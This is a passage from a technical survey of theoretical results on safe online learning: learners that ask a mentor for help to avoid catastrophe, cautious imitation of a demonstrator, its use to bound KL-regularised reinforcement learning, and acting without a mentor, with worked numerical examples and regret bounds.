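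Even so, a learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. In the proof, situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and advice about one section is no evidence about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, L is 1 and the learner asks 300 times in 100,000 rounds. It has to guess in at least 700 sections, and about 35,000 of its actions are wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.025%, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 0.02%, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

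A learner that asked once in every section would be safe here. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, an adversary can choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions and still more slowly than T.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension, together with a limit on how narrowly the adversary can concentrate the situations. The algorithm combines two methods:

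- It runs Hedge on a finite cover of the class and updates the weights only after randomly timed questions to the mentor. One answer shows which policies in the cover agreed with the mentor, so the learner has full information in those rounds.
- It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action that Hedge has chosen.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk of each one. For situations described by a single number, there are about T^(1/3) mistakes with a risk of about T^(−2/3) each, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 100,000 rounds, that is about 46 mistakes with a risk of about 0.05% each, for a total risk of about 2%.

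The next table shows how these rates change with the number of coordinates that describe a situation, again without constants and logarithms.

| Coordinates | Added risk over 100,000 rounds | Questions in 100,000 rounds | Rounds until the added risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 14,700 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 31,600 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.58 | 76,000 | 10⁴² |

The theorem has no practical value with ten coordinates, and descriptions of prompts usually have hundreds. It does show that learning can be possible in principle despite catastrophic risk, even if the learner doesn't know at the start which actions are dangerous. But the learner is only about as safe as its mentor, and the mentor's policy must be in the class, which EXP4's regret bound does not require.

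The paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change later situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. They illustrate the difficulty with two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high rewards forever, and the other to "Hell", with low rewards forever. A learner without help can only guess which to take. Their definition of regret, like counterfactual policy regret, compares the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner in Hell has high regret.

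The proof reduces the new problem to avoiding catastrophe. If the total risk of an irreversible departure from the mentor's path is r, the expected loss of reward is at most about rT, because a departure can lose at most all the remaining reward. Since r approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per round does too. With ten coordinates, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^(21/22), which is about 59,000 for 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and the paper calls achieving the equivalent in real systems a major open problem.

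### Imitating a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses disagreement between candidates, instead of distance, to decide when the learner should ask for help. The learner imitates a demonstrator, and its candidates are models of what the demonstrator might do. The environment never resets and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The imitator starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then does the following in each round.

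1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps those that are still plausible. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it.
3. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

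Suppose there are two plausible models of the demonstrator, one giving action A 70% and action B 30%, and the other giving each 50%. The imitator takes A with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator the other 20% of the time. EXP4 would mix the two models by weight and never ask. If one plausible model gives an action zero probability, EXP4 might still take it, but the imitator won't take it on its own.

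The guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models. If its prior probability is w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With eight equally likely models, an α of 0.00125 makes this 99%. Under the same assumption, the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all rounds is at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often. But with eight models and two actions, this limit is about 2 × 10¹¹, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask in each of the first 200 billion rounds.

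The imitator asked far less in a small simulation, where the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of her choices and asked an average of 487 times per run, over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each. The clients would have quit if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their preferences, but none quit.

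The theorem most relevant to catastrophes limits how likely an event can be under the imitator when it is very unlikely under the demonstrator. As the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does the bound on its probability under the imitator, as long as the true model stays plausible and the environment doesn't depend on who chose each action. The theorem holds however bad the event is, because it bounds the event's probability and not its loss. But the bound is again weak. In the example with eight models and a series of just 100 rounds, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−128,000).

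Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's prior probability, and in practice no computer model matches a person exactly. They suggest that if the model closest to the person rarely causes some bad event, the imitator plausibly won't cause it often either, but they don't prove this.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses this imitator to restrain reinforcement learning. Developers often penalize a system for departing from a trusted policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(π/ν) over the system's actions, where π and ν are the probabilities that the system and the trusted policy give an action. If ν only approximates a trusted demonstrator's policy, it may give a harmful action too much probability, which makes the penalty too small. With high probability, the cautious imitator never gives an action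 more probability than the demonstrator would, so the penalty is at least as large as with the demonstrator's exact policy. An imitator that is too cautious can make the penalty infinite for every policy.

### Learning with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a system without a mentor. In each round, it can follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of zero and provides no evidence. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

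Exploring without regard to the input can make expected regret infinite. Suppose a policy's reward is 1 minus L times the input's distance from familiar inputs, and extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. A learner that tries the policy in the first round, whatever the input, then has infinite expected regret. The same is true if it tries the policy with any fixed probability, as standard bandit algorithms do.

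Caution doesn't always keep regret low either. Suppose all 100,000 inputs are at a distance of 100,000 and L is 1. The policy might earn 1 on every input or lose 99,999 on every input. A learner that never tries the policy gives up 100,000 in the first case, and a learner that tries it once loses 99,999 in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is at least about 50,000 whatever the learner does.

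Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that uses the policy only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, and only where earlier results haven't shown it to be harmful. The distance grows with the length of the series. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret per round approaches zero, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.
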